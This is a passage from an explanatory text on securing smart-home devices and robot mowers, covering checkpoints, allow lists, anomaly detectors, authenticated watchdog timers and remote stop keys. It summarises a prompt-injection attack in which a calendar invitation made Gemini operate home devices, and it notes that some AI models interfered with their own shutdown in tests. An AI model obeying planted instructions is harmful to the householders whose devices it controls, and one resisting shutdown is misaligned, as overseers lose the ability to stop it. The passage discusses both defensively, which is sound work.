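Mazhar, Li and colleagues (2023), in *MAVERICK*, identified two gaps in earlier runtime systems. IoTGuard may be unable to add its code to an app that runs on someone else's server, and no app can prevent a person from turning a valve by hand. They also tried to make IoTGuard handle the sprinkler conflict and concluded that it could not, because the two rules affect each other through water on the floor rather than through messages.

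MAVERICK, a system by Mazhar and colleagues, puts a checkpoint between the devices and every service that commands them. The checkpoint records each device's state and drops any command that would lead to a forbidden state. It can also send corrective commands, for example to reopen a motorized sprinkler valve that someone has closed by hand. The researchers prove that no method can decide, for every possible system, whether corrective commands will restore a safe state. Under narrower assumptions, their tools can check a particular set of commands in advance.

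Such a checkpoint would have kept the back window shut, because a policy against opening it in an empty house applies whether the temperature reading is real or forged. But the checkpoint needs an accurate presence reading to apply that policy, and MAVERICK relies on devices to report their state accurately. An intruder who also forged the presence reading would get the window open.

### Homes run by language-model agents

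The rule checkers of 2018 and 2019 start from a list of rules, which a home run by a language-model agent may not have, because the agent decides what to do when it reads a request. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, showed how an outsider can exploit this in Google's Gemini assistant by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation. The instructions entered the conversation when the user asked Gemini to summarise upcoming appointments, and a later "thanks" from the user could make Gemini open the shutters or switch on a boiler.

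The calendar had the same role as the thermometer in the earlier chain. Rule-based systems had this weakness too. Among rules published on IFTTT in April 2018, Hsu and colleagues found one that turned emails into calendar entries and another that sent payments when a calendar entry had the right format. Anyone could have triggered a payment from a person who used both by sending them a correctly formatted email. A checker can find that chain by comparing the two rules, but it can't check rules that an agent hasn't yet created.

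A model can represent an agent as a compromised device that may issue any command it has permission to give. If the agent is permitted to open the window and switch off the alarm, the checker will immediately report a path to the forbidden state. The report is correct, but the owner has no faulty rule to repair and can only withdraw one of the permissions or enforce the limit outside the agent, as MAVERICK does for apps.

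The policies that Sapien fixes in advance would help against a hostile calendar invitation, but each one covers a single task. If the owner asks the agent on Monday to air the house when it gets hot, and on Tuesday to mow the lawn while everyone is out without setting off the alarm, two reasonable policies could together allow a window to be open with the alarm off and nobody home. A home agent therefore also needs a list of forbidden combinations that applies across all tasks.

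### Can appliances bring down a power grid?

Devices in different homes can also have a combined effect because they draw on the same electricity supply. Power stations must match demand from moment to moment. If demand jumps, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If it falls too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse.

*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulates an attacker who switches on many high-wattage appliances at once. It assumes that the attacker already controls them. In a small model of the western American grid, a 30% jump in demand disconnected every generator. To cause that jump, the attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners, which use about 1 kilowatt each, or 18,000 water heaters, which use about 5, in the area. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% increase in demand, or about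 210,000 air conditioners, overloaded one line after another until 263 had failed and 86% of the load had lost power.

Mowers would be less effective than electric cars for attacking a power grid because they draw much less power. If each charger draws 150 watts, a town's 10,000 mowers add 1.5 megawatts when they all start charging in the same minute. Matching the 210 megawatts in the Polish simulation would take 1.4 million mowers, or 30,000 electric cars on 7-kilowatt chargers.

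Huang, Cárdenas and Baldick disputed the blackout prediction in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (2019). They simulated a large North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and modelled its protective equipment in more detail. Attacks could split the grid or force it to cut off some customers in a controlled way, but the protections prevented a system-wide blackout in a wide range of cases. In *MaDIoT 2.0* (2022), Shekari, Cárdenas and Beyah modelled an attacker who knew where and when the grid was least stable. This attacker switched appliances on at those places and moments rather than everywhere at random times, which made the attacks more dangerous.

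All three results come from simulations, and they differ mainly in how much protection the grid has and how much the attacker knows. The 2019 study is a good reason not to treat the Polish figure as a general threshold. However, when a grid cuts off some districts to save the rest, hospitals in those districts can still lose grid power.

### Who could hold a limit on the group?

A limit on a group needs someone who can observe the group and act in time. There are three main candidates:

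| Who holds the limit | What they can observe | What they miss | A limit they could enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home hub | Messages between devices in one home | Devices that connect directly to their maker, and all other homes | Never open the window while the house is empty and the alarm is off |
| Maker | Its own devices in many homes | Other brands in the same home | Never start more than a set number of chargers in the same minute |
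| Grid operator | Frequency, and the load on lines and substations | Which appliances cause the load, and who switched them on | Cut off some demand when frequency falls too low |

The hub is a good place to stop dangers inside the home, provided that the devices' traffic passes through it. Celik and colleagues put IoTGuard on a local server so that users would not have to trust a cloud provider. But a hub that can command every device can make them all fail together. IoTGuard and MAVERICK both rely on a hub that nobody has tampered with. An intruder who took it over could open the window and silence the alarm directly, without triggering a chain of rules, so the lift switch and other limits on single devices must keep working without the hub.

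The maker can prevent a sudden jump in electricity demand, before the grid operator notices anything, by building a random delay into each charger so that devices responding to the same cheap night tariff don't start together. Britain has required this of new home car chargers since 2022, with a default delay of up to ten minutes. Spread evenly over ten minutes, 30,000 cars would add 0.35 megawatts of demand per second instead of 210 megawatts at once.

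The delay works well against accidental coordination, but it works against a hijacker only if he can't switch it off, so it should run on a separate controller that remote commands cannot change. A maker's central limit has the same weakness as Yarbo's shared password, since whoever takes over the maker's cloud service controls both the fleet and the limit on it. The grid operator's automatic cut-off doesn't depend on that service, but it also disconnects people whose appliances weren't involved.

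## Watching and restricting devices through the network

A home router can protect against a single device as well as a group. Almost everything a mower sends or receives over Wi-Fi passes through the router, which can block a connection or raise an alarm. The router is also separate hardware, so an intruder who takes over the mower's main board, and can switch off any safeguard that runs there, would still have to break into the router to change its rules.

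*N-BaIoT* (Meidan, Bohadana and colleagues, 2018) gives practical reasons for monitoring devices from the network. Nobody can count on every maker to install a detector, and many devices lack the computing power or battery to run one. A router can monitor every device on its network, including those whose makers have gone out of business.

The separation isn't complete. Mirai infected routers as well as cameras, so a router with a factory password can be infected by the same attack as the devices behind it. A device with its own mobile connection bypasses the router. *IDIoT* (Barrera, Molloy and Huang, 2017) gives the example of the Amazon Kindle, which could download books over built-in 3G. A Yarbo mower with 4G can also bypass the router.

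### What a router can read in encrypted traffic

If the mower encrypts its connection to the cloud, the router can't distinguish "return to dock" from "start the blades". It can still record which server the mower contacts, when, and how much data goes each way. It can often learn the server's name too, because many devices look it up through unencrypted requests to the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. The port number indicates the type of service, such as 23 for Telnet, the remote-login service that Mirai exploited.

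Even unencrypted content is hard for a home router to check. *Machine Learning-Based Early Detection of IoT Botnets Using Network-Edge Traffic* (Kumar, Shridhar and colleagues, 2020) rules out deep packet inspection, which examines message contents, because it takes too much computing power and needs special hardware.

A newer option is to check the settings that a device and server agree on when they start an encrypted connection. IANA's *Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD)* (2018), the registry for the allow-list standard described below, now lists an extension for TLS, the most common encryption protocol. The extension lets a manufacturer describe the settings its device normally uses, so a router can flag malware that connects with different ones.

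### An allow list for the mower

An allow list is a list of permitted network connections, with everything else blocked. It suits devices that do only a few things. Barrera and colleagues counted the internet domains that various devices contacted, mostly in the first 12 minutes or so after power-on. A Fitbit scale contacted one, a Nest smoke alarm four and an Amazon Echo 13, while an Xbox contacted 57 and a laptop 101. A short list would therefore be enough for the scale, but nobody could write a useful one for the laptop.

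The Manufacturer Usage Description (MUD) is a standard way for makers to supply such lists. Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, also known as RFC 8520, set out how it works. For the mower, the steps would be:

1. When the mower joins the network, it sends a web address that identifies its model.
2. The nearest router or switch passes the address to a MUD manager, a program that administers the rules.
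3. The manager downloads the maker's file from that address and checks its digital signature.
4. The manager may ask the network's administrator to approve the mower and its rules.
5. The manager translates the file into rules for this particular network and installs them on the router or switch.
6. When the mower disconnects, the manager removes the rules.

The router then blocks anything the file doesn't permit, except looking up internet addresses and checking the time, which the standard allows by default. Lear and colleagues call the file's contents suggestions because the local administrator has the final say.

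In plain words, the mower's list might be:

- The mower may connect to the maker's cloud service and send it up to 50 megabytes a day.
- It may download firmware from the maker's update server.
- It may ask the home router for internet addresses and the time.
- It may answer the owner's phone on the home Wi-Fi.
- The router blocks everything else, in both directions.

These rules would stop a mower infected with Mirai from scanning random addresses or flooding a website. They would also protect the family's laptop from the mower, but only if the router enforces them on traffic between devices in the home as well as on internet traffic. A basic MUD file can't set the daily data limit because it can only accept or drop traffic. IDIoT, built by Barrera and colleagues, can also limit how often a device connects and how much it sends.

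With IDIoT, a security firm or a group of enthusiasts could write the list instead of the maker, or the router could let the device connect freely for a while, record what it does, and then permit only that. Barrera and colleagues recorded what a weather station, a light bulb and a digital scale did, checked the resulting lists by hand, and enforced them on a Raspberry Pi placed between the devices and the router. The scale worked normally. The weather station uploaded its scheduled readings, but pressing its button for extra ones exceeded the limit of six connections an hour. The bulb responded more slowly because the phone was now on a separate network and its commands had to go through the cloud.

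The paper concludes that this prototype showed Mirai-style attacks can be prevented, but the tests it describes checked only whether the devices still worked. The conclusion is plausible anyway, since firewalls routinely block unlisted addresses.

### Keeping the list accurate

A mower's connections change over its life. In *Methodology for Characterizing Network Behavior of Internet of Things Devices*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, Watrobski, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) note that a device may behave differently during setup, in normal use and after a software update. An inaccurate file can stop the device from working properly or leave it vulnerable. They warn that even the maker may be unable to test every situation that affects what the file should list.

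New firmware might store the mower's garden map on a different server. The router blocks that server until it has the new list, and until then the mower can't load its map. Under the MUD standard, a maker can tell managers to wait up to 168 hours between checks for a new file. A maker that sets the full 168 hours should publish the new list at least a week before the firmware. Alternatively, the new firmware can send a web address with a new version number, which points the manager to the new file immediately.

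Recorded lists are riskier. If the mower checks for updates once a month, a 12-minute recording will probably miss the update server, and the router will then block the mower's security fixes. Barrera and colleagues say a list must include updates, but they leave how to update the lists themselves securely to future work.

MUD, like the mower's firmware, depends on the security of the maker's servers and signing keys. An intruder who controls them could publish malicious firmware together with a list that permits its connections. Lear and colleagues recommend asking the administrator to approve a changed file, but in a home the administrator is usually the owner, who has little basis for refusing. They also warn that whoever acquires a maker's domain name may be able to supply files that MUD managers accept as valid. However, a list the router already has doesn't expire while the mower stays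 connected, so it can keep protecting the mower after its maker closes.

A hijacked mower could also send the web address of a product with broader permissions. To counter this, the standard puts the address in the device's certificate, so the allow list works best on devices that already have the individual keys described earlier.

Few homes can use any of this yet. *Defining the Behavior of IoT Devices Through the MUD Standard*, a research review, describes MUD as "not yet widely deployed in real-world scenarios". This is probably because makers have no incentive to describe their devices to the network unless it would otherwise refuse the devices access, a problem Lear and colleagues identified in the standard.

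### Learning a device's normal traffic

An anomaly detector learns a device's usual traffic and raises an alert when the traffic departs from that pattern, so it doesn't need a list from the maker. Because it doesn't look for particular attacks, it could in principle flag new ones, including those by self-spreading AI programs.

Meidan and colleagues built a separate detector for each of nine commercial devices, including doorbells, cameras and a thermostat, and infected the devices in their laboratory with Mirai and another botnet program, BASHLITE. The method has four parts:

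- **Features.** Each time a packet (a small unit of network data) arrives, the detector calculates 23 statistics, such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets. It does this for five periods, from the last tenth of a second to the last minute, which gives 115 numbers.
- **Baseline.** An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, trains on normal traffic only. It reconstructs familiar traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly.
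- **Threshold.** The detector marks a packet as abnormal if the reconstruction error exceeds the average error on a second set of normal traffic plus one standard deviation.
- **Alert.** The detector raises an alert only if it has marked more than half of a run of recent packets.

The last step was necessary because the threshold alone wrongly marked about 5 to 7% of normal traffic as abnormal. If these errors were independent and occurred 6% of the time, most packets in a run of 11 would be wrongly marked only about once in 60,000 runs. Meidan and colleagues needed runs of 20 to 82 packets to eliminate false alerts on their tuning data, which suggests that the errors cluster. A single unusual event, such as a large download, can make many packets in a row look abnormal.

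*Anomalous Communications Detection in IoT Networks Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2019) tested a related method, training a model on legitimate traffic from a test network of four smart-home devices to learn their normal communications. Depending on one setting, the model detected 86.9–91.2% of attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1–0.5% of normal traffic. Four devices are too few to show how well the method would work across a town.

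A detector can also correctly report a change in a device without identifying the cause. *IoT Behavioral Monitoring via Network Traffic Analysis* (Sivanathan, 2019) reports over 94% accuracy in detecting attacks and firmware changes in ten devices, but an owner needs to know which of the two has happened. Kumar and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by looking for known signs of infection. Their system first checks a home's combined traffic for signs of scanning, then looks for the device that exchanges regular messages with a botnet's command server. The system covers only botnets with a central server.

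### Detectors on unfamiliar networks

Recent tests suggest that a detector trained on one network may work poorly on others, a problem for a company that wants to train one detector and install it in every home. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on labelled normal and attack traffic from one test network, then tried them on two others without retraining. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alarms that are correct. Scores fell from about 0.97 on the original network to 0.18–0.28 on the second and 0.09–0.13 on the third.

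On the third network, attacks made up 7.3% of the traffic, so if a program had flagged everything, 7.3% of its alarms would have been right. The trained models' alarms were right only 5.0 to 7.2% of the time.

The models had learned a shortcut. One relied most on a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of attack traffic on the training network but less than 0.5% on each of the others. The third network was also an especially hard test because its records lacked four of the models' 16 inputs.

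Additional training helped some models, but it requires labelled attacks, which a household doesn't have. With 14,805 labelled samples from the second network, one model's score rose from 0.17 to 0.64, but another didn't improve with any amount tried.

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026) found the same weakness with other data. One of its three models detected only 5.41% of attacks in an unfamiliar dataset, although it used just seven features.

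These studies tested models trained on examples of attacks. A detector that learns each device's normal traffic on site avoids part of the problem because it doesn't have to transfer to another network. But *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) points out that the method of Meidan and colleagues needs a new model for each device and can't cover device types it hasn't trained on. Every new mower would therefore need a training period in its own garden.

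### A thousand false alarms a day

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when few devices are compromised. Suppose an internet provider monitors 1,000,000 devices, of which 100 are compromised. Its detector catches 99% of the compromised devices and wrongly flags 0.1% of the healthy ones each day. That gives 0.99 × 100 = 99 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The probability that a flagged device is really compromised is:

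P(compromised | alarm) = 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Improving the detection rate to 100% would add one true alarm. Reducing the false alarm rate matters far more:

| Healthy devices wrongly flagged per day | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99 | 10 | 91% |

Published false-alarm rates can look low because they are often calculated per packet or per short period rather than per day. If a detector checks each device every minute and wrongly flags a healthy one 0.1% of the time, it produces about 1.4 false alarms per device per day, or 1.4 million a day across the provider's million devices.

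One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for more evidence. *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2024) adds a method that accumulates evidence over successive observations until there is enough for a decision. A simple version would require alarms on two consecutive days. If the errors are independent, this leaves about 98 true alarms and one false alarm. But a healthy mower that looks odd on Monday because its owner has changed the schedule will probably look odd on Tuesday too. If half of the false alarms recur, 500 remain, and about 16% of the alarms are true. Waiting another day also gives an intruder more time.

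The detector is much more useful during an outbreak. If 100,000 of the million devices are compromised, the same rates give 99,000 true alarms and 900 false ones.

### Harm that looks like normal traffic

An outsider who sent commands through Yarbo's broker would have used the same service as the owner, so an allow list would have let the commands through. Anomaly detection might also have missed them. For one doorbell, Meidan and colleagues' detector examined packets in runs of 82 and raised an alert only if it marked at least 42 as anomalous. An attack that floods a website easily sends that many, but a command to start the blades may take only a few packets.

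Barrera and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their system. A hijacked weather station could still send gigabytes of data to its maker's servers, because the list permits that connection. Limits on data volume reduce this abuse, but they don't reduce the danger from one harmful command. The mower itself has to reject that command, by checking the owner's signature or enforcing its safety envelope.

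If the mower already belongs to a botnet when training starts, the detector learns the botnet's traffic as normal. To avoid this, Meidan and colleagues record a device's traffic immediately after installation, which works for a clean new mower but not for an infected second-hand one. Comparing the mower with others of the same model could expose an infection on that mower, but not a hidden service that the maker had installed on every unit, as Unitree did on its robot dogs. To detect such a service, someone independent of the maker has to decide which connections the device needs.

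**Some physical harm leaves no network trace.** A stuck lift sensor changes nothing in the mower's traffic. If the planner drifts towards mowing at dusk, the mower may exchange the same messages a few hours later than usual, and the 115 features don't include the time of day. The mower's separate safety chip could send signed reports of physical events, such as the blades turning while the machine is tilted. But if the chip's own tilt sensor fails, the reports will be wrong too.

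### Who answers the alerts?

If each device has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm each day, the owner of one mower gets a false alarm about every three years, but a home with 85 devices gets one about every 12 days. Most owners can't investigate these alarms. Barrera and colleagues recall that people who used firewalls on their own computers often responded to repeated prompts by allowing every outgoing connection.

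An internet provider could employ people to handle the alerts. In the example above, 1,099 alarms at ten minutes each would take about 183 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts. That seems affordable for a company protecting a million connected devices, if ten minutes is enough to investigate a mower whose owner the staff don't know.

Automation can reduce the work. *MADEA* (2025) combines network monitoring with attestation, in which a suspicious device provides evidence of the software it is running. A failed check would make an alarm much more credible, but a pass is weaker evidence that the device is safe, because malware may have arrived after start-up.

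*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a system that automatically withdraws a device's network access after an alarm. Its evaluation used one Raspberry Pi with a motion sensor and did not include attackers who knew the alarm thresholds.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

The traffic records used to detect a hijacked device also reveal a household's routines. Sivanathan identified 28 types of device from their network behaviour with over 99% accuracy, and also inferred whether a device was starting up, idle or in use. Similar records could show when someone gets up, leaves home or opens the mower's app, even if every message is encrypted. Whoever controls the router could use them to monitor the rest of the family.

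Sending the records outside the home exposes them to more parties. In the design by Kumar and colleagues, home routers send summaries of their traffic to a central service that trains the detectors. MUD poses a smaller privacy risk, because the web address that a device sends reveals what the device is. Lear and colleagues warn that an attacker can also use this information to work out which vulnerabilities to try.

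Much of the analysis can stay in the home. Meidan and colleagues' detector can train on a batch of measurements and then discard it, and the router could send out only an alarm, with the owner's permission. But an outside investigator will often need the deleted details to decide whether the alarm is false.

An allow list avoids most of this conflict because the router can check each connection against the list without keeping a history. For a robot mower with only a few legitimate connections, an allow list is the better protection to install first. Anomaly detection is worth adding where someone has agreed to investigate the alarms and the household has agreed to let that person see the records.

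## Stopping a device and restoring it

An alarm is useful only if someone can act on it. If an investigator concludes that an intruder is steering the mower, someone has to stop it and later make it fit to use again. People can intervene in five ways, some of which fail when the mower's main software no longer carries out commands.

| Power | What it does | Does it work without the main software's cooperation? |
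|---|---|---|
| Cutting power | Stops the motors | Yes, if the switch breaks the circuit itself; no, if it only sends the software a request |
| Entering a safe state | Turns the blades off and brakes the wheels | Yes, if a separate safety chip does it |
| Quarantine | Blocks the mower's network connections | Yes, at the home router, but not over the mower's own mobile link |
| Revoking credentials | Makes servers reject the mower's certificate or a user's login | Yes, on the servers, but not for keys stored on the mower |
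| Restoring trusted software | Replaces the intruder's program with approved firmware | Only if other hardware can force a restart into recovery code that the intruder can't change |

The mower has its own battery, so unplugging the dock doesn't stop it. A good emergency stop breaks the motor circuit directly and stays pressed until a person at the machine releases it. It should leave the computer on, because shutting it down would erase malware like Mirai from working memory, along with evidence of how it got in. However, someone has to walk up to a machine with spinning blades to press the button.

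Quarantine and revocation only affect connections, so a mower that navigates by itself keeps mowing. Quarantine can also block the maker's stop command and the repaired firmware, so the router should leave open the connections that carry them. If a thief steals the owner's phone, the cloud service can revoke the phone's access immediately, but a mower that checks the phone's signature itself will accept it until someone deletes the phone's key from the mower.

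In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, which is another reason not to route a stop command through the program it is meant to stop.

### The watchdog timer

A watchdog timer is a hardware clock that resets a device unless it receives the expected signal in time. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, published by In Compliance Magazine, describes the early version as a dedicated chip beside the processor, typically connected through a single pin. The mower's main program might send the signal once a second. If the program freezes, the signals stop and the timer restarts the mower.

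This works well against crashes but not against intruders, because an ordinary timer doesn't check which program sends the signal. A hijacker's program can send it just as the original program did.

Xu, Huber and colleagues (2019), in *Dominance as a New Trusted Computing Primitive for the Internet of Things*, replaced the signal with a message that only a remote server can sign. Their system, CIDER, aims at what they call dominance, meaning that the server can choose any software and force the device to run it within a fixed time, even while an intruder controls the device. On the mower, it would work like this:

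1. After every restart, a small recovery program runs before the mower's firmware. It checks that the server has approved the firmware.
2. The program write-protects itself with a latch, a lock that software can close but only a restart can open.
3. It sets the timer to, say, ten minutes, gives it the server's public key and starts the firmware.
4. Before the time runs out, the firmware gets a random number from the timer. It sends this to the server with signed evidence of which firmware is running.
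5. If the server approves, it returns a signed ticket containing the same number and an amount of extra time.
6. The timer checks the ticket and extends the deadline. If no valid ticket arrives, it restarts the mower, and the recovery program can download approved firmware.

As in attestation, the signature and the random number rule out forged and reused tickets. If an intruder's program stops requesting tickets, the mower restarts.

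However, CIDER doesn't detect intruders. Like other start-up attestation, it misses malware that arrives later, so the server would keep issuing tickets until somebody raised the alarm. The delay before a forced restart therefore depends on how quickly monitoring detects the malware.

A device can also be unsafe while it restarts. Legitimate firmware can read the deadline and park the mower before the restart, but a hijacker's program won't. The motor circuits therefore have to switch off by default whenever the processor restarts, or the mower could keep moving with its blades turning while the recovery program loads.

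### What the authenticated timer costs

None of the three boards that Xu and colleagues used had an authenticated timer, so they attached a second board to provide one. Its main chip cost less than $3 in bulk, and they estimated that a simpler pair of chips would cost less than $1. The Raspberry Pi module also needed a $2.09 security chip to protect its secret key and a soldered wire so that a restart would reset its storage.

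*The Lazarus Effect* (Huber, Hristozov and colleagues, 2020) describes a system, Lazarus, that removes the need for extra hardware. It runs the timer in TrustZone, a protected part of newer ARM processors that the main software can't alter. Lazarus targets a class of chips that cost from a few cents to a few dollars. It took up 14% of the chip's permanent storage and reserved 2.5% of its working memory.

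It builds the authenticated timer on the chip's ordinary watchdog, which can wait only a few minutes on most chips. To get a ten-minute deadline from a one-minute watchdog, the protected code sets a counter to ten and restarts the watchdog timer each minute until the counter reaches zero.

| System and hardware | Added start-up time with advance approval | Without it | With a firmware update | Processing overhead, one ticket every 5 minutes |
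|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDER, HummingBoard Edge (about $240) | 0.27 s | 5.4 s | 14.6 s | 0.15% |
| CIDER, Raspberry Pi Compute Module 3 (about $35) | 0.48 s | 7.4 s | 19.5 s | 0.09% |
| CIDER, Nucleo-L476RG (about $15) | 4.34 s | 17.5 s | 30.2 s | 0.16% |
| Lazarus, NXP LPC55S69 | 1.45 s | 3.4 s | 15.7 s | 0.16% |

The update times aren't directly comparable, because CIDER installed a 4-kilobyte update and Lazarus a 58-kilobyte one. With a ticket every ten minutes, the overhead of Lazarus fell to 0.08%. A mower can easily handle that overhead, and an owner would hardly notice a start-up delay of a few seconds.

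Lazarus also protects against sabotage. An intruder might put the chip into a deep sleep that stops the watchdog's clock, or write to the storage so often that it wears out. The protected code therefore handles all requests to write to storage or change the power mode, and blocks the harmful ones. The prototype's Wi-Fi chip remained a weak point because it runs its own firmware. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that an intruder who overwrote this firmware could cut the device off from the server.

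### An attack from the router

Both systems assume that the server is secure, the hardware works as specified, and the attacker is remote and can't block the network indefinitely. To support the last assumption, Xu and colleagues cite the security company Symantec's finding that fewer than 1% of network-layer denial-of-service attacks in the third quarter of 2015 lasted more than 24 hours. That figure is old, and it covers traffic floods rather than quiet interference by a hijacked router in the home.

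In *Regaining Dominance in CIDER and Lazarus*, Al Atiiq and Gehrmann (2024) tested that second kind of attack on Lazarus. They put a router they controlled between the device and the server and used it to corrupt the messages that requested tickets. Al Atiiq (2025) reports in *Principles and Solutions for Improved Availability and Code Vulnerability Detection* that the device restarted every hour, the default timer setting, and was practically unusable between restarts. A known flaw in the operating system produced the same cycle, although the researchers had to modify the prototype to expose the flaw.

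In both cases the server couldn't tell whether the fault was in the network, which the network operator has to fix, or in the device's software, which needs new firmware. Al Atiiq and Gehrmann added one start-up mode that checks which problem the device has and another that keeps basic functions running during an attack. They report that their design was available 99.95% of the time under network attack, compared with 1.66% for Lazarus. The higher figure includes time in the second mode, when the device ran only basic functions.

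The result refutes the claim that recovery is unconditional. For a mower, the failure is fairly mild because it leaves the machine stopped on the lawn rather than moving toward a person.

### Standards that adopt the idea

The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security hardware, published requirements for latches and watchdogs in August 2022 and has been preparing a second version. In *Ensuring cyber resilience from the hardware up* (2025), the group describes watchdog counters managed by an authority outside the device. It suggests using them in airport displays and remote car chargers but names no product that uses them.

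The group has also added an Authenticated Countdown Timer to its standard for the TPM, a security chip common in computers. *TCG addresses the rise in cybersecurity threats with critical new features* explains that the timer can restart a compromised machine when it reaches zero. According to Embedded Computing Design's *Defeating the Rise of Cyber Threats with Latest TPM 2.0 Specification*, it can do so in future designs that give the TPM control over the device's power supply. A device with a chip that meets the standard could therefore still lack a working reset if the timer isn't connected to anything that can restart the device.

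### How long should permission last?

CIDER's tickets are a form of expiring permission, which lets a device act only until a deadline unless someone renews the permission. The mower's safety chip could apply the same rule directly to the motors, stopping the blades and braking the wheels when permission runs out.

Suppose the mower must renew its permission every 10 minutes, and the maker revokes that permission just after a renewal. At 0.5 metres per second, the mower can still travel 0.5 × 600 = 300 metres, enough to leave the garden and cross several roads. If the maker revokes permission at a random moment between renewals, the mower can travel 150 metres on average.

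CIDER lets firmware collect a ticket in advance that permits one restart, so the device doesn't have to contact the server at every start-up. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that compromised firmware can therefore survive one more reset after the server has discovered the problem. An intruder who broke in again after that restart could get another ten minutes and another 300 metres, which would double the maximum.

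A shorter permission reduces this distance but makes healthy mowers more dependent on the server. If the server is down for more than 10 minutes, every mower stops. If each mower waits until its deadline to renew, even a five-minute outage would stop about half of those at work.

Asking early helps. If permission lasts for a time T and the mower requests a new one at intervals of r, it can survive an outage of at least T − r, while a revoked mower moving at speed v can travel up to v × T. With a request every minute, this gives:

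| Permission lasts | Distance after revocation | Outage a healthy mower can always survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 60 m | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 300 m | 9 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1.8 km | 59 minutes |
| 24 hours | 43.2 km, if the battery lasted | 23 hours 59 minutes |

A permission that lasts a few minutes seems about right for a mower, because an unnecessary stop only leaves some grass uncut. Because permission expires, quarantining the mower also stops it. Once the router blocks the mower's requests, the safety chip stops the motors when the current permission ends, even if no stop command gets through.

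If the maker went out of business, its server would stop issuing permissions, and every mower it had sold would stop for good. CIDER lets a signed update replace the server's key in the device, so a closing company could transfer control of its mowers to a successor, but someone would have to do this before the deadline passed. Letting the owner's phone renew permission over the home Wi-Fi would avoid the problem, but a thief with the phone could then keep the mower running.

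### When off is dangerous

Switching off is safe for a mower, but other devices need a different safe state.

Al Atiiq gives the pacemaker as an example of a device that could not tolerate a 48-hour interruption. If a patient's heart doesn't beat reliably on its own, even a few seconds without pacing can be dangerous, so the 4.34-second restart in the table would be too long. The safe state is pacing at a fixed rate, from a circuit that the networked part of the device can't switch off.

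Ignoring air resistance, a drone whose motors stop in flight falls ½ × 9.81 × t² metres in t seconds. That is about 10 metres during the 1.45 seconds that Lazarus adds and about 92 metres during CIDER's 4.34 seconds. The flight controller therefore has to keep running on its own chip while the main computer restarts. Its safe state might be to hover and then land, but the battery limits how long it can hover, and the ground below may be a motorway. The right action depends on where the drone is, so the flight controller needs a way to determine its location without the main computer.

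In winter, restarting a heating system for 30 seconds makes no difference to a house, but a long outage does. Suppose it is 20°C indoors and −10°C outside, and the difference halves every 35 hours once the heating is off. After 48 hours the house has cooled to about 1.6°C, and pipes in the outer walls may have frozen. An overheating boiler should be turned off, but if the controller has only lost contact with its server, it should keep the house at a modest temperature such as 12°C, with a mechanical cut-out in case the boiler gets too hot.

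Xu and colleagues handle devices like these with a safe mode, a write-protected copy of simpler firmware that runs when the server is unreachable. In their example, a lift keeps carrying passengers with its network connection off and loses only its remote diagnostics. A safe mode also suits the heating controller. It doesn't shorten the interruption during the restart, so it can't replace the separate circuits in the pacemaker and the drone.

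### One stolen key, a whole fleet stopped

A remote stop can also be misused to disable devices that are working properly. In 2010, a former employee of a car dealer in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's login to disable more than 100 customers' cars through a system meant for people who missed their payments. Someone who stole the stop key for a whole fleet could disable every device at once. If the devices were heating controllers in winter, this would be far worse than most of the hijackings the key is meant to end.

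CIDER doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that nobody compromises the server. Expiring permission makes the problem worse in one respect, since an attacker can stop the fleet by disabling the server, without stealing any key. An attacker who steals the key that signs the tickets can also keep hijacked mowers running after the maker has tried to stop them.

Authority can be split by requiring signatures from any two of three people for a fleet-wide command. If each person's key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that a thief gets at least two is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. Splitting authority needn't make a genuine stop harder to issue. If each person is unreachable 10% of the time, at least two are available 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for one person acting alone. Both results assume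 that thefts and absences are independent, but three keys on the same office network could all be stolen in one break-in.

Makers can also stagger commands so that devices don't all obey at once. Each device's safety chip might delay a fleet-wide command by up to 60 minutes, depending on its serial number. If staff noticed a false stop after six minutes, about a tenth of the fleet would have stopped, and they could cancel the command for the rest with a separate key. The chip has to enforce the delay, because a thief would send commands to every device at once. In a real hijacking, though, half of the devices would still be running 30 minutes after the stop command. The delay is therefore a poor choice for mowers, where a false stop does little harm, but a reasonable one for heating. Makers should release new firmware in stages for both devices, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

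A physical switch on the machine is the most direct answer to the objection, because a remote thief can't press it. On a heating controller, the switch could restore basic local operation after a false stop. On a mower, it could let the owner mow for a day without the server's permission, but only with the network connection off, so that a hijacker couldn't exploit it.

The composite mower should be easier to stop than to restart. Either the owner or the maker should be able to stop it alone, but after an emergency stop the blades should turn again only when someone at the machine releases the button. A false alarm across the fleet would then require thousands of owners to go out to their mowers, but that inconvenience is worth accepting to prevent someone from starting the blades with a stolen key.

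## Legal duties on makers and sellers

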